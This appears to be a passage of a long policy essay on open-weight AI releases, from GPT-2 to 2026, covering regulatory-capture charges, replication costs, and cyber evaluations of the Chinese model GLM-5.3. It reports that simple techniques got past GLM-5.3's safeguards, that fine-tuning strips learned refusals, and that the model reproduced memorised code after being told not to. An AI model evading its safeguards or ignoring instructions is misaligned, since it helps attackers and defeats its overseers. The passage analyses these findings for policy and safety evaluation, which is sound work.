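Early warnings can do harm if they make people stop believing later ones. Suppose a company holds back ten models and only the tenth is dangerous. Stopping the tenth release may justify nine unnecessary delays, but people have to take the tenth warning as seriously as the first. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, the comparison with GPT-2 gave sceptics an obvious reason for doubt. Anthropic's best answer was the thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found, which were stronger evidence than any precedent.

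If withholding GPT-2 was a rehearsal for later release decisions, people should have learned something from it that they used in those decisions. The best evidence that they did is that Amodei helped announce that OpenAI would withhold GPT-2 and was running Anthropic when it withheld Mythos. But he may have kept the views he already held in 2019 without learning anything from the GPT-2 decision.

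OpenAI did not treat its own example as binding. In January 2025, Altman admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss that August and presented its testing as an example for others. Wallace and colleagues, who had retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could, hoped their method would help developers estimate the harm from future open-weight releases.

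Testing a large model by retraining it to be harmful is a more useful precedent than withholding GPT-2, because a developer can copy the test whatever it then decides to do. The precedent is also easy to ignore, because the test takes money and skill, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run it. Developers will be expected to run the test only if customers or governments start asking for the results.

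### A ban as a precedent, and two plans for testing

In July 2026, Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, used the precedent argument against restrictions, saying that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would "create an awful precedent" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Replit builds its services on other companies' models, and Catasta also welcomed the pressure that Chinese models put on prices.

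Catasta was talking about a government rule, which companies cannot ignore as they could ignore OpenAI's example in 2019. A government that bans one group of models for security reasons may find it easier to ban another. The worry had some basis, because the US government had forced Anthropic's two most advanced models offline the month before. Forlini suggested that OpenAI, too, might fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. But a government can reduce the risk of a bad precedent by writing a narrow rule, as well as by having no rule. A rule that covers any model with a specified dangerous ability is harder to extend to other models than one that covers models from a disfavoured country.

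Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing comes closer to such a rule. In his reply for Anthropic, he wrote that testing should show whether open models pose extra risk, rather than governments deciding in advance. He pointed to industry proposals to test the most capable models from any country and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Politico reported on 5 August that the White House's plan for vetting advanced models would exempt open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the plan (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The plan followed an executive order of 2 June, and the White House had not yet published it.

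| | Anthropic's proposal | White House plan, as reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | All sufficiently capable models | The strongest models from American developers |
| Does it cover open weights? | Yes | No |
| Which dangers? | Hacking, biological weapons and poor alignment | Hacking |

The exemption made some sense at the time because, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted, open models did not yet match the best American ones. But a minimum level of capability would also exempt weak open models, and only until they became strong. Under the reported plan, a closed model might go through review in January, and an open-weight model with the same hacking skills could appear in July without any review. Yet only the closed model's developer could still add safeguards or switch the model off if a problem emerged after release.

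The better defence of the exemption is that the plan was voluntary, so a Chinese developer could refuse to take part and publish anyway. Including open models might therefore have burdened only the American companies that cooperated. A weaker defence is that by July the government would already know what a model with those skills can do. This is partly true, but a test of the closed model would not show how easily someone could retrain the open one for an attack.

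Even a voluntary plan can create expectations. If the leading American companies all submit their models, customers may start to distrust closed models that have not been through the process. The exemption would lead people to expect open-weight models to skip the process, and companies that build their businesses on the exemption would probably resist any later attempt to remove it.

### Precedents in other countries

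The argument works only if other developers follow the precedent, including those in other countries. Even within the United States, OpenAI's example did not stop a group at Brown University from publishing its own version of GPT-2. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had said in 2018 that limiting the spread of AI code was unlikely to work fully, because some people would not comply and well-funded groups could steal it.

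A precedent that only some laboratories follow might still help. In the earlier example, ten laboratories each had a 10% chance of releasing a model, which gave a 65% chance that at least one would. If five of them ruled out release, the overall chance would fall to 41%. But the laboratories that follow a cautious example are probably the ones that were already cautious. Suppose those five each had only a 2% chance of releasing the model, and the other five each had an 18% chance. Persuading the cautious five would then lower the overall chance only from 66% to 63%.

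By 2026 many of the less cautious developers were outside the United States. An expectation influences developers when ignoring it would damage their reputation, lose them staff or reduce their sales. A Chinese company that gains customers by publishing its weights is unlikely to stop because American researchers disapprove. Z.ai gave defenders early access, which shows that cautious practices can appear in China too, but it did not have to give up publishing to do so.

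Rules have the same problem unless governments agree on them. Zelikman called for multinational agreements in 2019. Amodei thought China might accept cooperation on biological weapons. That would be a bargain based on a shared danger, so it would not depend on anyone following an American company's example.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Crootof gave a reason for caution that applies whatever other developers do. Researchers can publish withheld work later, but they cannot take back what they have published. OpenAI reversed its decision to withhold GPT-2 within nine months, but it could not have reversed a full release in February. Waiting makes sense if a developer expects to learn something useful in the meantime and the delay does little harm. Crootof also warned against taking this too far, because nobody can predict every misuse and a developer that waited for certainty would never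 publish anything.

A developer cannot undo the release of a model, but it can change its practice with the next one, as OpenAI did in 2020 and again in 2025. A developer that releases a harmless model can still withhold a dangerous one later, and withholding the harmless model would not commit it or anyone else to being careful with a dangerous one.

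## The charge that safety warnings serve the company that issues them

A company that calls its own model too dangerous to release also implies that the model is powerful. Critics say such warnings work as advertising, because a dangerous model attracts journalists, customers and investors. They also say the warnings encourage governments to pass rules that the company can afford to follow but its rivals cannot. In 2019, critics mostly made the first accusation, against OpenAI. The second became common in 2023, when governments were seriously considering AI laws, and by 2026 Anthropic faced both.

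### GPT-2 and the press

OpenAI told selected journalists about GPT-2 before announcing it, on condition that they not publish until an agreed time. According to The Next Web, about half of OpenAI's email was about GPT-2, and the other half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. Headlines merged the two into a story about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not been sure whether GPT-2 was dangerous.

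Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language had reacted mostly negatively. They thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be holding it back to generate hype. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the full model's results before any researcher he knew of.

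The digital rights group EFF made the most useful criticism because it did not depend on guessing OpenAI's motives. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points about the dangers and had given access to journalists but not academics, so outsiders could not tell how advanced or frightening the model was.

EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher reports a flaw privately, waits for the software's maker to fix it, and then publishes. No company could fix society's vulnerability to fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academics the full model, and doubted that any organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work.

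Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, took the accusation of hype seriously in *OpenAI's GPT-2* but did not endorse it. He pointed out that publicity probably brought a non-profit more donations, and admitted that outsiders could not know whether OpenAI mainly wanted influence and money. He believed that OpenAI cared about misuse, partly because he knew many of the people involved, a reason that carries little weight for readers who do not know them. But he thought the questions OpenAI had raised deserved an answer even if its motives were bad.

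Lowe also gave OpenAI credit for publishing hundreds of unselected samples and stating how many attempts each showcased sample had taken. OpenAI had therefore supplied reasonable evidence of what GPT-2 could write, but very little that anyone would use it to do harm.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the company worried about impersonation and fake news, and wanted a discussion of how to assess such risks. In August he told MIT Technology Review that researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating some. Connor Leahy talked to the company's staff and wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that they had discussed the decision far more than the announcement suggested. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

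These answers could not settle the question, since a cynical company would have said much the same. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher whose post Zeus News reproduced, thought both sides were partly right. In his view, OpenAI often talked about misuse and might well have been alarmed by GPT-2's output, but it also had a history of using its blog to win attention for immature work.

By 2025, OpenAI had many products to sell and a commercial reason to play down danger. In a post that March, it described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked this to an old expectation that very advanced AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, replied that none of the caution had rested on that expectation. He thought OpenAI's new account put the burden of proof on anyone who urged restraint (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses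 the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that the post felt like marketing, which shows that critics can make this charge against reassurances as well as warnings.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to control them in their own favor. In AI, the worry is partly that fixed costs are harder on small companies. If a safety test costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends half.

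In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for regulation. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things," according to Fortune (2023). That September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat", Fortune reported. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had given critics some support in March, when he said that competition was a stronger reason for secrecy than safety was.

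Andrew Ng, who had taught Altman at Stanford, made the accusation more bluntly in October. According to Business Insider, he told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. Elon Musk replied that the risk came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, also responded, and Ng's explanation fits him poorly because he had left Google that year and no longer had an employer to protect.

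In a post of 29 October that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He accused Hinton and Yoshua Bengio only of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. The motive behind a warning does not determine whether the resulting rule will be good or will protect large companies. That autumn, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture.

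### The accusations against Anthropic

After Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, a US senator called for tougher regulation. LeCun criticized Anthropic again, accusing it of using questionable studies to frighten people into restricting open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

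Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos revived the accusation. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Amodei and Clark had helped write the GPT-2 announcement, and summed up seven years of their conduct as "Scare, hype, release." Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6, which had already found more than 500 serious flaws and scored 66.6% on a hacking test where Mythos scored 83.1%. Newport concluded that the ability was not new, and that outsiders could hardly judge the improvement while Anthropic kept the model private.

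In July 2026, the dispute over Chinese models revived the charge of regulatory capture. According to PPC Land, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

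Sacks repeated the accusation in August, and Amodei answered that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, notes that many of the rules Anthropic favoured exempted companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. In 2025, for example, Anthropic proposed disclosure rules for developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. By August 2026, its own revenue was running at $65 billion a year.

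Such exemptions are a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but a weaker one to the complaint about open models. The open-weight developers that put the most pressure on Anthropic's prices have strong models and may be too large to qualify for an exemption. Open models would also have more trouble passing a test of whether users can remove their safeguards. A reasonable safety rule could therefore help Anthropic's business, whatever Amodei intended.

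Other critics accused Anthropic of caring too little about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill the company had drafted was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's safety "branding" with its attempt to build AI that improves itself. It came out on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported that critics thought the listing would test the company's promise to put safety before commercial success.

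### What the signatories of the July letter sell

The same suspicion applies to companies that defend open weights. All but a few of the 25 original signatories of the letter Nvidia published on 24 July had a commercial interest in the outcome. The later signatories named below are examples from a much longer list.

| Main business | Signed at launch | Joined later | How open weights can help them |
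|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell | AMD, Intel | More models create more demand for hardware |
| Cloud computing and business technology | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines to run the models |
| Models with open weights | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection | Nous Research | Restrictions could stop their releases |
| Hosting models | Hugging Face | Together AI, Fireworks AI | They have more models to host |
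| Software and online services | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Notion, Uber | Cheaper models cut their costs |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | General Catalyst | Start-ups they fund can build on free models |
| Non-profit work and advocacy | American Innovators Network, Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI | Openness is part of their mission |
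| Closed models | None | OpenAI, Google | Little direct help, and more competition |

The other two original signatories were Arena, which ranks AI models, and Mariana Minerals, a mining company. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) observed that none of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft's cloud business resells OpenAI's. It also explained that open models suit Nvidia particularly well because many of the organisations that run them, unlike Google and Amazon, don't design their own chips and have to buy them from someone else.

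Reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. PPC Land counted 77 a few days after publication but wrongly dated all the signatures to 24 July. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and the copy of Nvidia's letter on Microsoft's website had more than 270 signatories on 3 August.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that the three big companies missing from the letter on launch day, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google soon signed, but their signatures don't prove much, because the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to take both sides of the dispute.

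It is unclear whether restricting open-weight models would make closed laboratories richer. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that competition from open models could reduce the laboratories' profit margins, but that restrictions could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might also reduce margins.

Supporters of openness have also made false claims that served their interests. In a written statement to the US Senate, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, warned about regulatory capture and claimed that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their answers. The problem had not been solved, and researchers still cannot fully explain how large models work.

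### What a motive can show

A motive to warn can make a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain warns about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a warning from this expert raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%. A company that profits from warnings also warns about 90% of dangerous models, but about 60% of safe ones, so its warning raises the chance only to 27%.

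The company's motive makes its warning weak evidence, but does not lower the chance of danger below the original 20%. If Anthropic profits from fear, that is a good reason to ask for better evidence, but not a reason to think its models are safe. Likewise, Nvidia's profits justify asking for better evidence that open models help defenders, but don't show that the claim is false.

Better evidence would let people check the claim without trusting the company. For a claim about a model's hacking ability, that means publishing the tasks, the number of attempts, the failures, and the results of older models and of people working without AI. Anthropic published a long technical report, the *System Card* (2026), on the day it announced Mythos. But outsiders could not repeat the tests without access to the model, so independent evaluators would need access too. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are easier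 to check because outsiders can download the model.

Evidence from people with different interests also helps in judging a company's warning. Mozilla signed the July letter, yet it had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after using Mythos. That supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos could find real flaws, but not its decision to withhold the model.

The best evidence on the charge of regulatory capture is what companies privately ask governments to do. According to PPC Land's summary, one source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The summary does not name the laboratories. The proposals, and the names of those who made them, would test Amodei's denial much better than Anthropic's share price would.

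## Early assumptions that were dropped or reversed

People still suspect that companies issue warnings or reassurances for profit, much as they did in 2019, but the facts of the dispute have changed a good deal. By 2026, five assumptions generally accepted in the first debate had proved wrong or were no longer central. Each change strengthens some of the returning arguments and weakens others.

### From code to weights

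In 2016, Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing "all relevant source code and platforms" and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He also imagined a far more extreme form, with webcams and microphones running all day in the laboratory so that outsiders could follow the research. Neither his definition nor his examples included trained weights.

It was sensible at the time to value the method above any single trained network. Researchers shared trained networks, but a network usually did one job, such as recognising objects in photographs, and a competent group could train its own. GPT-2 helped to change that because people could use the same weights for many jobs. Solaiman and colleagues listed programs that people had built on GPT-2 within nine months of its first release. These programs completed code, corrected grammar, wrote poetry, ran games and answered medical questions.

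Bostrom thought companies might still profit from research they had published, because copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, and the inventor has the market to itself in the meantime. Releasing weights gives away the implementation as well as the idea, so anyone who downloads them can skip that work. A cloud company with the right hardware can sell access to a new open-weight model almost as soon as its developer posts it.

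Weights, however, are easier to test for harm than research papers, which cannot be run. Bostrom considered exceptions to openness for particular uses, and noted that nobody was asking for open-source code for autonomous weapons. But he thought most basic research was too general for such exceptions, since the same algorithm could serve almost any purpose. A trained model is general too, but testers can give it a specific task, such as breaking into a simulated network, and see how well it does. Amodei's proposal to test models before release depends on this, and a regulator could hardly have applied it to papers and algorithms.

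A rival also learns less from weights than from a paper. A company that downloads Kimi K3 can run it, modify it and train on its answers, but the weights do not show how Moonshot built the model or how to build a better one. The change from code to weights therefore weakens the argument that openness lets careless developers overtake careful ones. It strengthens worries about misuse, because someone who wants to do harm needs a working model more than an explanation of one. But developers often publish both weights and a paper. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published a paper describing how it had trained the model.

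### Who can rebuild a model

By November 2019, OpenAI thought relying on secrecy was pointless because, as Solaiman and colleagues wrote, "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release". Brown University students had just replicated GPT-2 using about $50,000 worth of computing time.

The best models of 2025 cost far more to train. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for V3, the model it used to make R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million, roughly 110 times the students' figure. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025. That is nearly 10,000 times the students' figure.

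DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the experiments that came before the final training run. An outsider would have to repeat some of them or guess, as Connor Leahy did with GPT-2, but a wrong guess about a model like V3 would cost millions of dollars.

The "someone else" who might release an equivalent model is therefore now a publicly traded company such as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, rather than a pair of students. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion and its revenue at $105 million, so investors were evidently paying for what they expected the company to build next.

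The argument that someone else will release a model anyway has survived, even though fewer outsiders can now build one, because those few have good commercial reasons to publish. If only three of the ten laboratories in the earlier example could build the model, with each as likely to release it as before, the chance of a release would fall from 65% to 27%. But companies that win customers by publishing are much more willing to publish. If each of the three had a 60% chance of releasing the model, the chance of at least one release would be 94%.

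Agreements and rules are more practical when they involve fewer parties. A government can identify three companies, negotiate with them, and try to limit their supply of chips. It could not have done the same with every student who had access to a free computing programme.

Two parts of the old assumption remain true. Outsiders can still rebuild older models, since the cost of matching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. And people who could never afford to build a leading model can afford to modify an open-weight one, because they download the product of the expensive training for free and pay only for the changes. In 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3's main run cost.

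### The leaders close and the followers open

In 2016, the strongest laboratories were also fairly open. Bostrom wrote that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and that all four companies had released software for building AI systems. OpenAI, then a few months old, had "openness explicitly built into its brand identity".

Bostrom thought hiring was an important reason for laboratories to publish their research. Researchers wanted to publish because it built their reputations, and this probably mattered most to the most capable young researchers, whom every laboratory wanted. Ilya Sutskever had told his co-founders much the same in private. But Bostrom also observed that companies were more secretive when their AI work was closer to a product. Within a few years the leading laboratories were selling their models and had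 become more secretive.

OpenAI went from publishing its research to selling access to its models, and later released gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed. In July 2026 it signed the letter in favour of open weights but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its president, Greg Brockman, posted a warning on 17 August about open-weight models whose hacking skills were at or near the state of the art.

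Meta changed its policy more often. It restricted access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, published the weights of its best models in 2024, stressed the risks of such releases in 2025, and returned to open weights in August 2026.

Chinese companies took the role people had expected OpenAI to play. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) says their open-weight models are popular worldwide because they cost little to run and are easy to modify. Publication can also bring in business. A month after announcing GLM-5.3, Z.ai said that 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and operations, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. Computer security was the first specialised field in which the model earned substantial revenue.

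Bostrom had imagined a different kind of open developer, one that published more than was good for its profits, perhaps out of altruism. He thought such a laboratory would probably speed up research overall, but he also cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions can drive out so much commercial research that growth slows. Dean Ball later made a similar argument about open weights. An altruistic laboratory might stop publishing if convinced that publication did harm, but a company that depends on publication for customers will be harder to persuade.

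The reversal strengthens the argument for delay. If the leading laboratory had published everything, as OpenAI's founders told the public it would, everyone would have gained access to each new ability at once. Because the leaders are closed and the open developers are some months behind, defenders now get a warning period even if nobody plans a staged release. The reversal also complicates the argument about concentrated power, since the models meant to counterbalance the strongest ones are by definition weaker.

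Some followers have begun to add their own delay. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with its security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them for almost any purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, and have set no date for lifting the restriction.

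### What people did with GPT-2

OpenAI mostly feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce fake text, and Solaiman and colleagues hoped that delaying the model's release would teach the public "to mistrust everything they read a little more".

OpenAI divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three groups. Those with little skill or money did little more than talk on the forums OpenAI was watching. A second group, with moderate programming skills, could build harmful products such as spam tools. Some programmers connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, and people discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no code or instructions for either. It saw only a few explicit public plans for misuse.

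OpenAI could say much less about the most capable group, which included governments and sophisticated criminals. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but not what they had learned or whether they went on to use the models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that threats from less capable groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

This is good evidence that GPT-2 did not cause a sudden wave of amateur propaganda, but weak evidence about secret government work. It also covers only nine months, and the largest version was not public for most of them. The researchers expected trouble if someone built an easy service for producing text in bulk, as face-swapping apps had let people with no technical skill make fake videos. OpenAI began selling a text-generating service seven months later.

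### From fake text to hacking and biology

Hacking and biological weapons replaced fake text as the main worries in the debate over open weights. Bostrom had already mentioned in 2016 that people could use AI to launch cyberattacks, and the 2018 report on malicious use had discussed computer security at length. But GPT-2 could at most write a plausible paragraph about breaking into a computer, while some models in 2026 could break into one themselves.

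This also changed the kind of evidence available. The harm done by a false news story depends on who reads it and whether they believe it, so Cornell's researchers had to ask people how credible GPT-2's stories were. A tester can run a program that attacks a browser to see whether it works. Evidence about biology is less direct because nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would produce a dangerous virus, so OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied on written questions and laboratory protocols.

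The change strengthens the case for restricting some models. Hugh Zhang's distinction between deceptive and destructive technologies supported releasing GPT-2, but it also supports withholding a model that could help someone make a virus.

It also changes what a delay can achieve. People can use the time to learn to distrust what they read, but protecting a hospital's computers requires someone to repair their software.

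### GLM-5.3 under test

Anthropic made the most direct case against a particular open-weight model on 29 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Z.ai's model could build complete working attacks on its own, as Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

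They concluded that the model's "lax safeguards" had significantly increased malicious people's ability to hack, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit from the same ability.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so readers had good reason to want a second opinion. CAISI had published its own assessment on 17 September, and the security company Irregular published another in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with an evaluation that the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in detail in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate.

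| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 410 attempts to build a complete attack | 50 succeeded | Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Attack code for 41 known flaws, scored out of 16 | 8.34 on average | Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 |
| Irregular | 13 simulated attacks with several stages | Completed 3 at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test |
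| CAISI | Several tests of hacking ability | Best open-weight model to date | About 4 months behind leading US models |
| Epoch AI | Index combining several tests | Top open-weight model | 6–7 months behind closed models |

The difference between 50 and 56 successes in Anthropic's test is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on one kind of task, but the other results suggest that it was well behind the best closed models on long attacks. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, and closed models had improved since then.

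The Japanese evaluation shows how easily a test can miss a dangerous ability. On 2 October the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2 and decided to repeat the test with the newer model. The test used known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models submitted attack code to a program that ran it and scored it out of 16, with full marks for code that could make V8 do whatever the attacker chose.

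GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 on average, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute's staff found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that affected how the testing software handled the model's reasoning, and reran the test. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. 日本時事新聞 put the estimated cost of running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks at $679, or less than $17 each.

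A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than its predecessor. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on testing before release, including Amodei's. Although a high score proves that a model can do something, a low one may mean only that the testers used the wrong settings. An attacker with the weights can keep trying different settings until they run out of money.

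The institute tested V8 on its own, without the other protections in a real browser, so its results do not show that GLM-5.3 could take over somebody's computer. The flaws were also already public, so the model might have seen solutions during training. AsiaOne reported that in separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after researchers had told it not to, which makes this concern more plausible.

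However, memory cannot explain all of the model's results. According to 证券时报, Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and confirmed, in an isolated setting, that an attack using them worked. The model probably has real hacking skill, though tests based on known flaws may exaggerate it.

Independent testing by Irregular also supports Anthropic's criticism of the safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the findings. When it announced the model, it had described three layers of protection. One detects abusive requests before they reach the model, another checks the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and the third is training the model to refuse. Z.ai said that only the training would remain effective once the weights were public.

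Anthropic's comparison with Claude therefore partly compares a downloadable model with a hosted one. It fairly describes what an attacker would find, but it does not show that Anthropic could have trained a downloadable model to resist the same techniques.

Less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had a similar score on one important test. This supports those who think withholding a model achieves little. But defenders had used those months to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and they might have found far fewer if GLM-5.3 had come first.

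### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

GPT-2, released in 2019, had no safeguards to remove. It was trained only to continue text, and would continue propaganda as readily as anything else. Developers now train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a released model can be safer than its abilities alone would suggest. But because refusals are learned, further training can remove them, as OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss showed.

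Refusals also vary between developers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. That resistance matters to a business that uses the model unchanged and wants to stop strangers from misusing it, but not to someone willing to retrain it.

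A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then attacked the models with further training on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, on 300 million tokens (pieces of text), while most safeguards added at the end of training fail within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

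The filtered models could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search engine. Filtering therefore does less to stop an attacker who knows where to look, though such an attacker also needs the model less. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.3. Only halving some of the biological text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, had made no noticeable difference.

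Filtering is harder to apply to hacking. Much of what a model needs to attack a program is ordinary programming knowledge, and defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers to fix them. A developer could remove a few specialised biology subjects and still sell a good general model, but few customers would want a model that knew little about software. Axios reported that Z.ai did the reverse with GLM-5.3, deliberately training it to find flaws by practising in controlled environments.

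Lasting safeguards would change the argument about replication, which assumes that a rival's version will be no safer. A careful developer could make its model safer than a careless rival's by keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of it. For now, this approach looks more promising for biology than for hacking.

### The hard takeoff and present misuse

Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI in 2015 depended on his belief that AI would go "from infrahuman to superhuman intelligence very quickly". Bostrom did not commit to a particular speed, but he too was mainly concerned with competition "around the time of the introduction of advanced AI". Neither could test a premise by examining the systems he was writing about, because they did not exist.

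The change began with GPT-2. OpenAI justified its caution by citing misuse of a model it had already built, and did not mention in its announcement an AI that might suddenly become superhuman. By 2026, most arguments over open weights concerned what people could do with existing models. For example, Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 compares two models on a list of software flaws, and Helen Toner's proposals for adaptation apply only to misuse by people.

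Arguments about existing models are easier to check, make a stronger basis for law, and have become more relevant as models have become more capable. But a person can still expect a hard takeoff after dropping it from an argument about open weights. *Pacing the Frontier* (which Amodei signed), the Center for AI Safety's statement about Anthropic, and the forecast AI 2027 all raise concerns about very fast progress.

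These people mostly worry about what happens inside the leading laboratories, whose best models are closed. If one of those models began to improve itself, releasing a weaker model elsewhere might make little difference. AISI estimates that open-weight models are at least four months behind in hacking, so a closed model that went from human to superhuman ability in two months would get there long before an open equivalent appeared. Open weights would matter more if only the leading laboratories paused.

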